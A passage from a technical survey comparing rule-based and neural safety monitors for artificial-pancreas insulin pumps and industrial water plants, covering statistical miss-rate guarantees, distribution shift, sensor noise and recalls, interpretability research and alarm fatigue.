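Rule 6 of the artificial pancreas monitor blocks an increase in insulin when glucose is low and falling while insulin on board is rising and above a threshold, β₆. If an engineer sets β₆ just below the lowest insulin on board in N independent hazardous runs of this kind, the rule catches all N. Its true miss rate is the share of future hazardous runs of this kind in which insulin on board is below β₆.

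Suppose that 1% of all such runs happen with less than 1.8 units on board, although the engineer doesn't know this. The rule misses more than 1% of future runs only if β₆ ends up above 1.8, which requires that all N runs had more than 1.8 units. Each run does so with probability 0.99, so the chance that all of them do is 0.99 multiplied by itself N times. For any miss rate e:

chance that the true miss rate exceeds e ≤ (1 − e)^N

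With 299 runs and e = 1%, the result is 0.0495, just under 5%. The engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. If many engineers each collected their own 299 runs, at most about one in twenty would set a threshold with a miss rate above 1%. An extra margin below the lowest run can only reduce the miss rate.

The scenario approach, a branch of optimisation theory, extends this to several thresholds. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, give a version that reduces to the following formula for d thresholds:

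chance that the true miss rate exceeds e ≤ Σ C(N, i) × eⁱ × (1 − e)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. For d = 1, only the first term, (1 − e)^N, remains. The formula depends on d because the single run closest to each threshold fixes that threshold. Twelve thresholds therefore depend on at most twelve runs. An engineer could delete all the other runs and get the same monitor, so those runs work like a test that the monitor has passed.

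The table shows how many independent hazardous runs the formula requires for 95% confidence.

| Fitted to the runs | For a miss rate below 5% | For a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 59 | 299 |
| One threshold, ignoring the most extreme run | 93 | 473 |
| Twelve thresholds | 361 | about 1,820 |

Discarding extreme runs can reduce false alarms, but the engineer has to decide before looking at the data how many to discard. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the argument to more general ways of discarding runs, which engineers already use when they design controllers.

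The same formula applies to testing any finished monitor on fresh runs. A neural classifier that catches all of 299 fresh hazardous runs also has a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The conclusion is the same if it misses 11 out of about 1,820, so fitting twelve thresholds requires as much data as allowing eleven misses in a test. The advantage of the rules is that engineers can use the same runs to fit them and to support the guarantee.

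A network can't do this, because one with tens of thousands of weights might memorise its training runs. If each of the 32,768 weights between the two main layers of the pancreas network counted as a threshold, the formula would require more than 3 million hazardous runs. The formula doesn't strictly apply to networks anyway, because it assumes a convex problem, in which any point between two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. Networks often do much better on new data than you'd expect from their number of weights, but someone has to test a network on fresh data to show that it does.

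Convexity also requires each hazardous run to be assigned to one particular rule that must catch it. If either of two rules may catch a run, a low threshold in one can make up for a high threshold in the other, but two intermediate thresholds may both miss it. The formula also assumes that some choice of thresholds catches every run. The guarantee does not cover false alarms or hazards in situations that no rule addresses, such as steady glucose with a lot of insulin on board.

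### Why simulated runs count for less

The artificial pancreas experiments had 882 runs per patient. On the Glucosym simulator, about a third of these were hazardous, an average of 299 per patient. That happens to be just enough for one threshold. With twelve thresholds, 299 runs support only the claim that the miss rate is below about 6%. The patient with the fewest hazards had about 59 hazardous runs, which support only the claim that it is below about 29%. These figures assume that all the hazardous runs were used for fitting and were independent.

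The 299 runs were not independent, because they came from one fault-injection grid that combined a limited set of errors and starting conditions in the same simulated patients. Two runs with the same frozen sensor reading and almost the same starting glucose can develop almost identically, so the second adds little information. If each run had nine near-copies among the others, there would be only about 30 independent runs, enough to support a miss rate below 9.5% for one threshold.

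The number of individual readings is even less informative. In their 2022 study of robustness, Zhou and colleagues list 1.32 million samples for each simulator, taken only five minutes apart in 8,800 runs of ten patient profiles. For judging whether shared thresholds will work for new patients, the sample size is closer to ten than to a million. If one threshold caught every hazard in ten randomly chosen patients, the same formula shows that up to 26% of new patients could still have hazards it misses.

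Choosing the patient, error and timing at random for every run would make the runs independent. But the guarantee would then apply only to the mix of errors that the researchers chose, and nobody knows whether real pumps fail in the same proportions. A fault that never occurs in the simulator also does not affect the threshold.

### Calibrating a neural classifier

Conformal prediction sets a limit on a model's errors by comparing new cases with a set of earlier ones. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) use it in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* to guarantee a limit on the miss rate of a warning system. The method adjusts the output level at which the network raises an alarm without changing the network itself.

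Suppose a trained classifier has scored 99 hazardous cases that were not in its training data, and the lowest score for "unsafe" was 0.31. The engineer sets the alarm level at 0.31. If the next hazardous case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100. The monitor misses the case only if its score is the lowest, so the chance of a miss is 1 in 100. This argument works for any network, however inaccurate.

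Guaranteeing a miss rate of 1% thus takes only 99 hazardous cases instead of 299, but this weaker guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of 99 cases that the engineer might have collected. For one particular set, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%, and the chance that it exceeds 3% is 5%. To be 95% confident that this particular monitor misses fewer than 1% of hazards, the engineer still needs 299 cases. O'Sullivan and colleagues explain this by proving that calibrating an alarm level in this way is a scenario problem with a single threshold.

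On this measure the network has an advantage over the twelve rules, which need six times as many hazardous runs. But the network also needs a separate set of runs for training, and an engineer could test the finished rules on 299 fresh runs too. The number of fitted values therefore matters most when hazardous runs are too scarce to set any aside for testing.

Conformal prediction assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old cases and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. This is weaker than assuming independence, because it allows later cases to be related to one another. Luo and colleagues point out that this may be enough for an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet, where many warnings could fail together. Individual insulin pump users face a similar problem. If one patient in a hundred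 reacts very unusually, the monitor could miss that patient's hazards night after night and still have an average miss rate of 1%.

In experiments with recorded traffic, a neural network predicted where other cars would go, and the system warned the driver if one was likely to come too close. Most experiments used only about 50 dangerous examples for calibration. The miss rate stayed within a guaranteed limit of 5%, and the false alarm rate was below 1% in many of the tests.

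Such a low false alarm rate depends on a good network, because a monitor that always raises an alarm would also meet the guaranteed miss rate. Luo and colleagues also prove that if a method uses only the order of the scores and has to work for any kind of data, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (1 + T) × e, where T is the number of hazardous examples and e is the guaranteed maximum miss rate. With 30 examples and a maximum miss rate of 1%, the monitor would have to raise an alarm in at least 69% of safe cases.

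They give false alarms a lower priority because an unnecessary warning may be only an inconvenience. In an insulin pump, however, a false alarm can cause harm that a guarantee covering only misses would not prevent. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps, which can report a blockage where there is none and then suspend insulin until the user responds. The company had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), a summary of the official notice.

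Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) also applied conformal methods to insulin control in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*. Their controller predicts glucose with a neural network and adds a safety margin based on the network's past errors. If glucose might still fall too low, the controller reduces the dose. It also applies fixed limits to glucose, its trend and insulin on board. Six simulated adults spent 84% of the time between 70 and 180 mg/dl and 9% below 70, compared with 78% and 22% for a standard controller. This is a large improvement, but clinical guidelines recommend less than 4% of the time below 70. The paper doesn't report how often glucose fell outside the predicted margin, so the experiment doesn't test the conformal guarantee.

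### When the patient or plant changes

A distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data used to develop a monitor and the data it receives in use, can invalidate both kinds of guarantee. Suppose a patient's hazardous runs under rule 6 were evenly spread between 2 and 6 units of insulin on board, and the engineer set β₆ at 2. Regular exercise then makes the patient more sensitive to insulin, so the same hazards occur with a quarter less insulin on board, between 1.5 and 4.5 units. The rule now misses every hazard below 2 units, which is one in six. The calculation behind the 1% limit was correct for the patient before the change, but the limit no longer holds.

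A calibrated neural classifier has the same problem. In its training data, 1.7 units may never have led to a hazard, so the classifier will probably give this case a low score. New hazardous cases are then more likely than the old ones to fall below the alarm level, and the assumption that all ranks are equally likely fails. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting a new calibration set after a shift, which they consider practical because they need so few dangerous examples. That may be true for cars, but collecting 50 such examples from a patient would mean 50 hazardous nights, which is far too many.

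The twelve pancreas rules have already shown this weakness in simulation, where they did worse when their thresholds came from other patients or from runs without injected faults.

Industrial plants change too, as machines wear and operators alter procedures. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, describe earlier work with two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed. The testbed had changed so much between recordings that a neural detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data. Retraining solved the problem, but if an attacker can falsify readings, a detector that is retrained may gradually learn to treat an attack as normal. A program that keeps refitting the thresholds of simple rules to live data would face the same risk.

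Simple range detectors also become less reliable when plants change. If a signal permanently moves outside its fixed range, the detector raises a false alarm that doesn't stop. Wolsing and colleagues avoided this kind of problem by leaving some signals out of their SWaT test.

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well automatic diabetes controllers treat new patients. They used eight learning algorithms designed to keep risk below a set limit. They trained each controller on one simulated patient and tested it on nine others. The table shows the average share of time in which glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dl for three of the algorithms.

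| Algorithm | Training patient | New patients | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 points. The exception, PCPO, performed poorly for every patient, so its score had little room to fall. Training on a single patient is an extreme case, and a manufacturer would normally use many. Still, all seven controllers had kept the training patient in range more than 80% of the time, and nothing in those results indicated that new patients would fare so much worse.

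Kwon and colleagues then added shields, monitors that change a controller's decisions when they look dangerous. A rule-based shield with fixed thresholds for glucose and insulin on board often made control worse than using no shield. When glucose was high, the shield gave so much extra insulin that glucose fell too low. It then recommended food, and glucose rose again.

Their other shield used a neural network to predict glucose over the next two hours. The network had learned several typical patterns of glucose change and combined them differently for each patient based on that patient's recent readings. With this shield, patients with type 1 diabetes spent on average 6 percentage points more time in range, and patients with type 2 diabetes and a pump gained up to 14 points. When the controller was very poor, however, the fixed rules sometimes worked better, because the predictive shield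 only adjusted the controller's suggestions.

These results are evidence against fixed thresholds, but they provide little evidence about which monitor recognises hazards more accurately. The rule-based shield failed because of how it responded, much as the fixed insulin corrections in the 2021 pancreas experiments caused new hazards. A monitor with the same thresholds that only blocked insulin or woke the patient would not have produced these swings. The neural shield also relied on simple rules near the danger zone. When glucose was between 60 and 80 mg/dl, it stopped using its predictions because small amounts of noise led to repeated unnecessary corrections. Below 60, a fixed rule blocked all insulin and gave the patient carbohydrates.

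Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the neural shield. The shield treats any predicted glucose below 80 mg/dl as dangerous, which is 10 above the usual limit of 70. If the network overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dl in at most 5% of cases, an action the shield permits will keep glucose above 70 at least 95% of the time. The guarantee applies only if that condition holds for the patient wearing the pump. The network was off by less than 3 mg/dl on average, but its training and test data came from the same simulator. The researchers warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make its predictions wrong, and note that the guarantees of earlier conformal shields often don't extend to such changes either.

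### Noise and small deliberate changes

Sensor readings contain errors even when the patient stays the same. In a 2022 study, Zhou and colleagues tested how well an MLP and an LSTM for the artificial pancreas coped with noise by adding random errors to the sensor values. The typical error ranged from a tenth of each signal's normal spread to the full spread. If glucose typically varies by 40 mg/dl around its average, typical errors would be 4 to 40 mg/dl. The upper end is well beyond what a working glucose sensor should produce.

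Noise lowered the LSTM's F1 score by 36.8% and the MLP's by 9.1% on Glucosym. The LSTM was probably more sensitive because errors in several past readings can add up in its memory. On the UVA-Padova simulator, the LSTM's score fell less, and the MLP's score improved as the noise increased. The MLP had missed many hazards there, and noise made it raise more alarms, some of which happened to be right. A higher score under noise therefore does not show that a monitor is robust.

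Small input changes can do more damage when someone chooses them to mislead the network. In one example, the classifier rated a command to keep the insulin flow unchanged as unsafe with 93.39% confidence, but after a tiny change to its inputs, it rated the command as safe with 99.98% confidence. Someone reading the second figure would have no reason to suspect that the case was close to the boundary. The changes were most effective when the simulated attacker had full knowledge of the network. Without that knowledge, they altered at most 23% of the LSTM's answers, about half as many as with it, and very few of the MLP's.

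Training with an extra penalty for contradicting the twelve expert rules reduced the share of outputs that changed under noise by up to 22.2% on average, and under deliberate changes to the input by up to 54.2%. The results without noise were mixed. On Glucosym, the MLP's F1 score rose from 0.89 to 0.91, while the LSTM's fell from 0.93 to 0.86. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless write that the method doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

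In this study, the rules had no learned thresholds for insulin on board. They scored far below the LSTM on both simulators and classified only 61% of UVA-Padova samples correctly. Expert knowledge was thus more useful for guiding training than as a monitor on its own. The study did not include rules with learned thresholds, which did much better in the group's other comparisons.

Zhou and colleagues added noise and deliberate changes to the neural networks' inputs but scored the rule monitor only on clean data. The study therefore shows that neural classifiers can be fragile and that rules can make them less so, but it can't show that rules are more robust than networks.

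Rules may have trouble too. Eleven of the twelve rules compare glucose with its target, and most also depend on whether glucose is rising or falling, which is hard to judge from noisy readings. Suppose glucose falls by 3 mg/dl every five minutes and each reading has an independent random error of typically 5 mg/dl. The difference between two neighbouring readings has a typical error of about 7 mg/dl, so glucose will seem to rise about a third of the time, and in those cases rule 6 will not apply. Comparing readings 30 minutes apart reduces such mistakes to about one in 200, but the monitor will react later when glucose changes direction.

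The effect of a reading error on a threshold rule is easy to calculate. If a reading can be wrong by up to 5 mg/dl, the error can change the result only when the measured value is within 5 mg/dl of the threshold. An engineer can list these cases and add a margin. For a neural classifier, a verifier would have to prove where errors can change the output, one region of readings at a time. But an attacker who knows the threshold can move a reading just past it, so a rule that tolerates small random errors isn't necessarily safe from deliberate ones.

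### When the sensor is wrong

Much larger sensor errors can defeat both kinds of monitor even when the monitors work as designed. On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give readings below the patient's true glucose. The cause was a fault on one production line, which had supplied about 3 million sensors in the United States alone. The FDA classed the recall as its most serious type, and its *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem as of 7 January 2026. These counts come from reports by patients and doctors around the world, and Abbott described the cases as only potentially related to the fault.

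Patients with falsely low readings may eat sugar they don't need or skip insulin they do need. An automatic pump could also wrongly withhold insulin. Suppose a patient's glucose is 220 mg/dl but the sensor reports 60. The controller stops the insulin, as rule 10 requires. If it tried to give insulin, which would be the right decision, the rule monitor would block it. A neural classifier trained on correct readings would probably also label the command unsafe. Both monitors would be guarding against low glucose while the patient's high glucose gets worse.

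In September 2024, epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024) reported the opposite fault, in sensors recalled because they could read too high, with two injuries and no deaths at the time. If glucose is really 60 and the sensor shows 160, either monitor would classify more insulin as reasonable, although it could cause a seizure or coma.

The pancreas experiments avoided this problem by assuming that the monitor received correct readings. A program can detect some sensor faults by checking the readings for sudden jumps or values that never change. But Luo and colleagues note that such plausibility checks can't catch a fault that leaves the readings physically possible. For example, a sensor that always reads 30% too low still produces a smooth, believable curve.

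Industrial plants have an advantage here because they usually have many sensors, and a monitor can use equations like GeCo's to check them against one another. An artificial pancreas normally has one glucose sensor. A program could compare the sensor's readings with a prediction based on past insulin doses, but an unrecorded meal or a long walk can also make glucose differ from the prediction.

A separate measurement is more reliable. Abbott advises patients to use a blood glucose meter when sensor readings don't match their symptoms, but this is little help while they are asleep. The FDA (2026) authorised the first wearable device that continuously measures both glucose and ketones in August 2026. The body produces more ketones when it lacks insulin, so if the glucose reading stays low and the pump has stopped, a rise in ketones could suggest that the reading is wrong. However, ketones also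 rise when people fast, and a fault in the device might affect both measurements.

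## Do people understand a simple monitor's alarms better, and does it help them?

An alarm can be easy to understand and still lead to the wrong decision, as when a rule monitor blocks insulin because of a false reading and displays a clear reason. In industrial plants, alarms from simple detectors often come from the sensor that an attacker has changed, while methods for explaining neural alarms often rank other sensors above it. Whether clearer alarms help people is less certain. In experiments on apartment prices, people who could see how a model worked were worse at correcting its largest mistake than people who couldn't.

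### The whole model, one alarm and the next step

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that the word "interpretable" covers several properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from inputs to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, number and calculation makes sense separately. A post-hoc explanation is given after a decision, for example by citing a similar earlier case, and may not show how the model works. Lipton also considers whether a model is informative, meaning that it helps a person decide. For example, a student who asks where to publish a paper learns more from a supervisor's reasons than from the name of a conference.

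The twelve insulin rules are simulatable, meaning that a nurse with a list of the patient's thresholds could work out by hand whether a command would raise an alarm. A decision tree with 1,000 end points is too large to simulate this way, but a single decision may take only about ten yes-or-no questions. A person can then follow every alarm from the tree without knowing when it would not raise one. Lipton adds that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers still use these terms. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limited the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

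A model is decomposable if people can understand each of its parts, and simple arithmetic doesn't guarantee that. The Hypotension Prediction Index is a weighted sum, but its inputs are 23 features of the blood pressure wave that mean little to most doctors. Familiar inputs can mislead too. Lipton points out that a model may link vaccination to a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs include signs of old age or a weak immune system.

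An engineer who approves a monitor needs to understand the whole model. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. They did die less often in the data, but only because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have denied these patients the treatment that kept them alive. A doctor who read the model could object to this rule. A test on past patients would not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in the test data had received the same extra care.

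When an alarm from rule 6 wakes a patient, the display can show that glucose is low and falling, that 3 units of insulin are still active, and that the pump was about to give more. The patient then has to choose between eating sugar, checking with a blood glucose meter and going back to sleep, and none of the twelve rules includes advice on which to do.

### Readable from the start or explained afterwards?

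The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that a simple explanation of a neural network can't match the network in every case, because then it could replace the network. If the explanation matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. A readable model avoids this problem because its calculation is also its explanation.

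Rudin also disputes that a readable model must be less accurate. She argues that when the inputs are meaningful quantities rather than, say, an image's pixels, a carefully built simple model often does about as well as a complex one. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences that predicts whether someone will be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used. The insulin experiments partly support her, since the fitted rules did at least as well as the networks, but a network did better at the driving task.

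In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that patients are better served by careful tests of a system's accuracy in a well-defined task than by a general preference for systems that people can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand how lithium works. They had good reason to use both drugs because patients got better. Medicine has also adopted treatments that had a convincing explanation but turned out not to work.

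London's argument is strongest where tests measure what happens to real patients, as drug trials do. The main accuracy figures for insulin monitors come from simulated patients, so reading the rules is one of the few ways to notice what the simulator left out, such as glucose readings that stay exactly the same. But London's warning applies to rules too. The engineers who wrote the roll-rate rule on Flight 903 had a plausible reason for it, and the rule still failed when the aircraft stalled.

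### How hard is it to find the shortest reason?

A sufficient reason for an alarm is a set of inputs that would have caused it whatever the other inputs had been. Short reasons are easier to take in. In the earlier example, glucose was 95 and falling, insulin on board was 3 units and rising, and the controller called for more insulin. Rule 6 fired on all four conditions. Suppose that rules 7 and 8 block the same command when insulin on board is falling or steady, and that 3 units is above their thresholds too. The alarm would then have sounded whether insulin on board was rising, falling or steady. A display that listed all the conditions of rule 6 would be accurate, but it would include the direction of insulin on board, which made no difference to the alarm.

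*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how much computation it takes to answer such questions about different models with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "fast" means the time grows only moderately with the size of the model. "Hard" means that any method that was fast for every model could also quickly solve the logic puzzles that make neural networks hard to verify.

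| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |

For a weighted sum, a program can easily find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the alarm. It ranks the inputs by how strongly each one pushes towards the alarm and keeps the strongest until the rest could no longer reverse the result. In a decision tree, the answers along the path to a decision always guarantee it, but often a smaller set would too. A program can quickly shorten the set by checking the answers one at a time and removing any that the decision doesn't need. Every remaining answer is then necessary, though a different set may be shorter.

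Explanations are harder to compute for rule lists than for single trees, which is surprising given how readable rule lists look. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, proved that even finding a reason with no unnecessary inputs is hard for rule lists in general. Several rules can together make an alarm certain when none of them does so alone, as rules 6 to 8 do in the example. Even when no inputs are fixed, checking whether an alarm is certain means checking whether any combination of inputs raises no alarm, which is already a hard logic problem.

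But Ordyniak and colleagues also proved that the problem becomes manageable when there are few rules. For the insulin monitor, a program can check every possibility. Four readings and a command have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, and the rules distinguish 1,296 cases, so it needs at most about 41,000 checks. Longer lists are often manageable in practice too. In *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) used logic solvers on lists from practical settings. The solvers found explanations very efficiently and could usually list all of them.

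If the small neural classifier for insulin takes the same inputs, it has the same 32 subsets of inputs to check. For each subset, a verifier would have to prove that changing the inputs outside it can't change the output. Today's tools could probably do this for such a small network. But the result would be less useful than a rule, because it would apply only to a glucose of exactly 95 and exactly 3 units of insulin on board, unless the engineer also verified a range around those values.

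A plant detector that reads the last 50 values of 51 signals has 2,550 inputs. Computing the exact reasons for an alarm is probably impractical for many networks of that size, so engineers use approximate scores. Barceló and colleagues warn that their results describe the worst case and measure how much computation is needed. The results don't show whether a person understands the answer.

### Which sensor did the attacker change?

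After an alarm, a plant operator usually needs to know first where to look. Wolsing and colleagues checked whether the alarms from two of their simple detectors showed this on SWaT. Gradient's alarms came from the signal that the attacker had changed in 21 of the 25 attacks it detected, and MinMax's did in 18 of 23. The operator can also see how far the signal went past its limit.

A neural detector's alarm typically depends on the total of its prediction errors across the plant, so the obvious way to find the source is to rank the signals by their individual errors. Another way is to use an attribution method, which scores how much each input contributed to the output. Some of these methods repeatedly make small changes to the inputs and record how the output changes. Others use the network's weights to calculate how strongly each input affects the total error.

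In earlier research, one group traced eight of ten SWaT attacks to the right place by looking at the few signals with the largest errors. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) reports a much larger test, with 156 manipulations of single signals, 67 from real attacks on SWaT and WADI and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. The researchers trained three kinds of neural network and two statistical detectors that model each signal separately, then ranked the signals by their errors when each detector first raised an alarm.

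| Detector | How it models the signals | Attacked signal ranked first | Attacked signal in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network (CNN) | Together | 39% | 68% |
| Gated recurrent network (GRU) | Together | 30% | 72% |
| LSTM | Together | 24% | 66% |
| PASAD (departure from a signal's usual pattern) | Separately | 18% | 47% |
| Linear prediction from a signal's own past | Separately | 8% | 35% |

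With the best network, an operator who checked the top-ranked signal first would have been wrong about six times in ten. The attribution methods didn't help at that moment. For all three networks, the three methods that had done best in a preliminary test ranked the attacked signal lower on average than the plain error ranking did.

Timing explains much of this. In one SWaT attack, the attacker raised the reading of a chemical sensor, but the GRU's error on that sensor was too small to set off the alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after the rest of the plant had reacted and other signals had become abnormal too. Attribution worked better when the 50 readings analyzed began just as the attack did. But an operator doesn't know when an attack began, and only about one detection in ten happened to come at a delay that gave roughly this timing. Attacks on components with only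 a few settings, such as valves, were especially hard to trace. Combining several attribution methods gave better results than any single one.

The bottom two rows of the table weaken the case for simple detectors. Both statistical detectors model each signal separately, as Gradient and MinMax do, yet did worst. Fung and colleagues think this is because such detectors can't account for links between signals, so they also flag components that are only responding to the attack. Gradient may avoid this because it reacts to a sudden jump within a second, before the rest of the plant can respond. If so, it should find the source less reliably when an attacker changes a reading slowly.

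The 84% for Gradient and the 39% for the best network also aren't directly comparable. Wolsing and colleagues used only SWaT and checked whether the alarms came from the attacked signal. Fung and colleagues used three plants and checked whether the attacked signal had the largest error at the moment the attack was first detected. A fair comparison would score both kinds of detector the same way on the same attacks.

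### Engineers reading GeCo's alarms

GeCo, which predicts each signal with a short equation, gives an operator more help in finding the cause of an alarm. Because each equation contains only a few other signals, a program can draw a map of which signals depend on which. In one SWaT attack, the attacker set a pressure reading far too high. Two equations failed, those for the pressure meter and for the water level in the next tank. An operator could narrow the search to these two, compare the predicted and measured values, and see that the pressure was well above its prediction. Across four datasets, excluding signals with no connection to the others, GeCo's alarms were on average half a step on the map from the attacked signal.

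Wolsing and colleagues also showed GeCo's alarms to six engineers in interviews that lasted 35 minutes on average. After an introduction to the water tank and one practice attack, each engineer saw three attacks and one false alarm in random order, and had to explain what had happened and how they would respond. The engineers misread only one of the 18 attack alarms. All six suggested sensible next steps, such as checking the real water level or switching a pump on and off to see whether the reading changed to match.

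The false alarm was harder to recognise. Three engineers recognised it, and two others said they couldn't find an attack. One of the two later said that "there will always be false positives" and that people who run such a plant would probably know whether the behaviour was normal.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional and personal contacts. The participants' jobs ranged from security consulting to software development, and none was described as a water plant operator. They looked at one small part of the plant, without time pressure or other alarms. Most importantly, no participant saw a neural detector's alarms for the same attacks, so the interviews show that engineers can understand GeCo but not that they understand it better than a network with a good display.

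### Clear models and uncorrected mistakes

The most careful evidence on whether readable models help people comes from outside medicine and industry. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of each apartment's features.

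In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, the researchers varied only how they presented the model. Some participants saw a model with two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights, and the other half saw a black box. The two models' rounded predictions were the same for nearly all the apartments in the test, so any difference between these groups had to come from the presentation. A fifth group had no model.

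As expected, people who saw the clear model with two inputs were best at guessing its predictions. In Lipton's terms, they could simulate it. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the black box with eight inputs followed theirs, even though following the model would have improved their estimates. In this experiment, they said they were slightly more confident in their model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

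The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants with a clear model could see the weight that caused the error, yet they stayed closer to the inflated price than those with a black box. For a less extreme apartment with two bathrooms, the groups stayed about equally close to the model's price. People without any model estimated that apartment's price better than people with one.

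A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave almost the same results. In the third, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with a clear model then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the difference between clear and black-box models almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible weights overloaded people, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms. This explanation fits the first two experiments, in which people found the clear model with eight inputs the hardest to simulate.

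A similar problem could arise when a glucose sensor wrongly reads 60. The rule "stop insulin when glucose is very low" is clear and generally correct, and a patient who reads it may be less likely to question the reading. The experiments suggest two precautions. The display could highlight anything unusual, such as a reading that fell faster than glucose normally can, and the patient could check for symptoms before looking at the monitor's reason. This section cites no test of either precaution with insulin pumps, and estimating prices at home is very different from responding to an alarm at night. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a readable rule makes people better at catching its errors.

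### An insulin controller that explains itself

A language model can write explanations that are much easier to read than any rule. In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, Sarkar (2026) trained two such models, each with about 8 billion weights, to imitate a neural insulin controller and generate a reason for every dose. In one example, glucose is 210 mg/dl and still rising an hour after a meal. The model gives 1.5 units of insulin, with the explanation that this should lower glucose without making it crash later. So far the system has controlled glucose only in simulated patients.

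In a human evaluation of 100 scenarios, more than 90% of the explanations agreed with the sensor data. The paper doesn't report who the raters were, how many there were or how they judged the explanations. One published example, rated outstanding in the evaluation, gives some reason for doubt. The model withholds insulin because glucose is 165 and "falling", and suggests a small snack if the fall continues. The earlier readings are listed as 150, 130 and 200. If the newest comes first, as it seems to in another example, glucose had been rising from 130 to 165. The explanation repeated the word "falling" from the model's input.

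Sarkar does not treat a language model's explanation as evidence that a dose is safe, because the model can write fluently and still be wrong. A separate set of fixed rules checks every dose before the pump delivers it. When a rule monitor blocks a command under rule 6, that rule's conditions fully determine the decision. A language model instead writes its explanation as additional text, which may have little to do with how it arrived at the dose.

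### Alarm fatigue

People stop responding to alarms that are usually false, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of them fatal (*Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals*, 2013). In some cases staff had switched the alarms off.

Many patients would probably stop reading alarms that are nearly always false, even if each one came with a clear reason. The fitted insulin rules raise three false alarms a day, so if a patient has one real hazard a week, only one alarm in 22 is right. With thresholds from other patients, the rules raise about 23 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in 160 would be right.

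The plant detectors also raise many false alarms, even when their alarms are easy to understand. On SWaT, Gradient alone raised 47 alarms that overlapped with an attack and 64 that didn't. It usually named the right signal when it detected an attack, but most of its alarms were false. The learned logical rules are just as easy to read, but they raised about 36 false alarms a day.

Clear alarms can at least reduce the time operators spend on false ones. Gradient's 64 false alarms amount to about 13 a day. If an operator needs ten minutes to trace each one through the whole plant, that adds up to more than two hours a day. If the alarm shows the signal and its limit, and the operator can check it in a minute by looking at the tank, the total is 13 minutes. This saving depends on the operator being able to tell that an alarm is false, and only three of GeCo's six engineers clearly could.

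## Which kind of monitor is easier to update?

Patients change, manufacturers replace sensors and operators run plants at new settings, so a monitor needs updates after installation. A short rule monitor is usually easier to update than a neural classifier, because an engineer who moves a threshold can list every decision that will change. Retraining a network can change decisions unrelated to the reason for the update. Rules lose much of this advantage when there are thousands of them or when they rely on other software that changes. With either kind of monitor, someone first has to notice that it is out of date.

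### Moving one threshold

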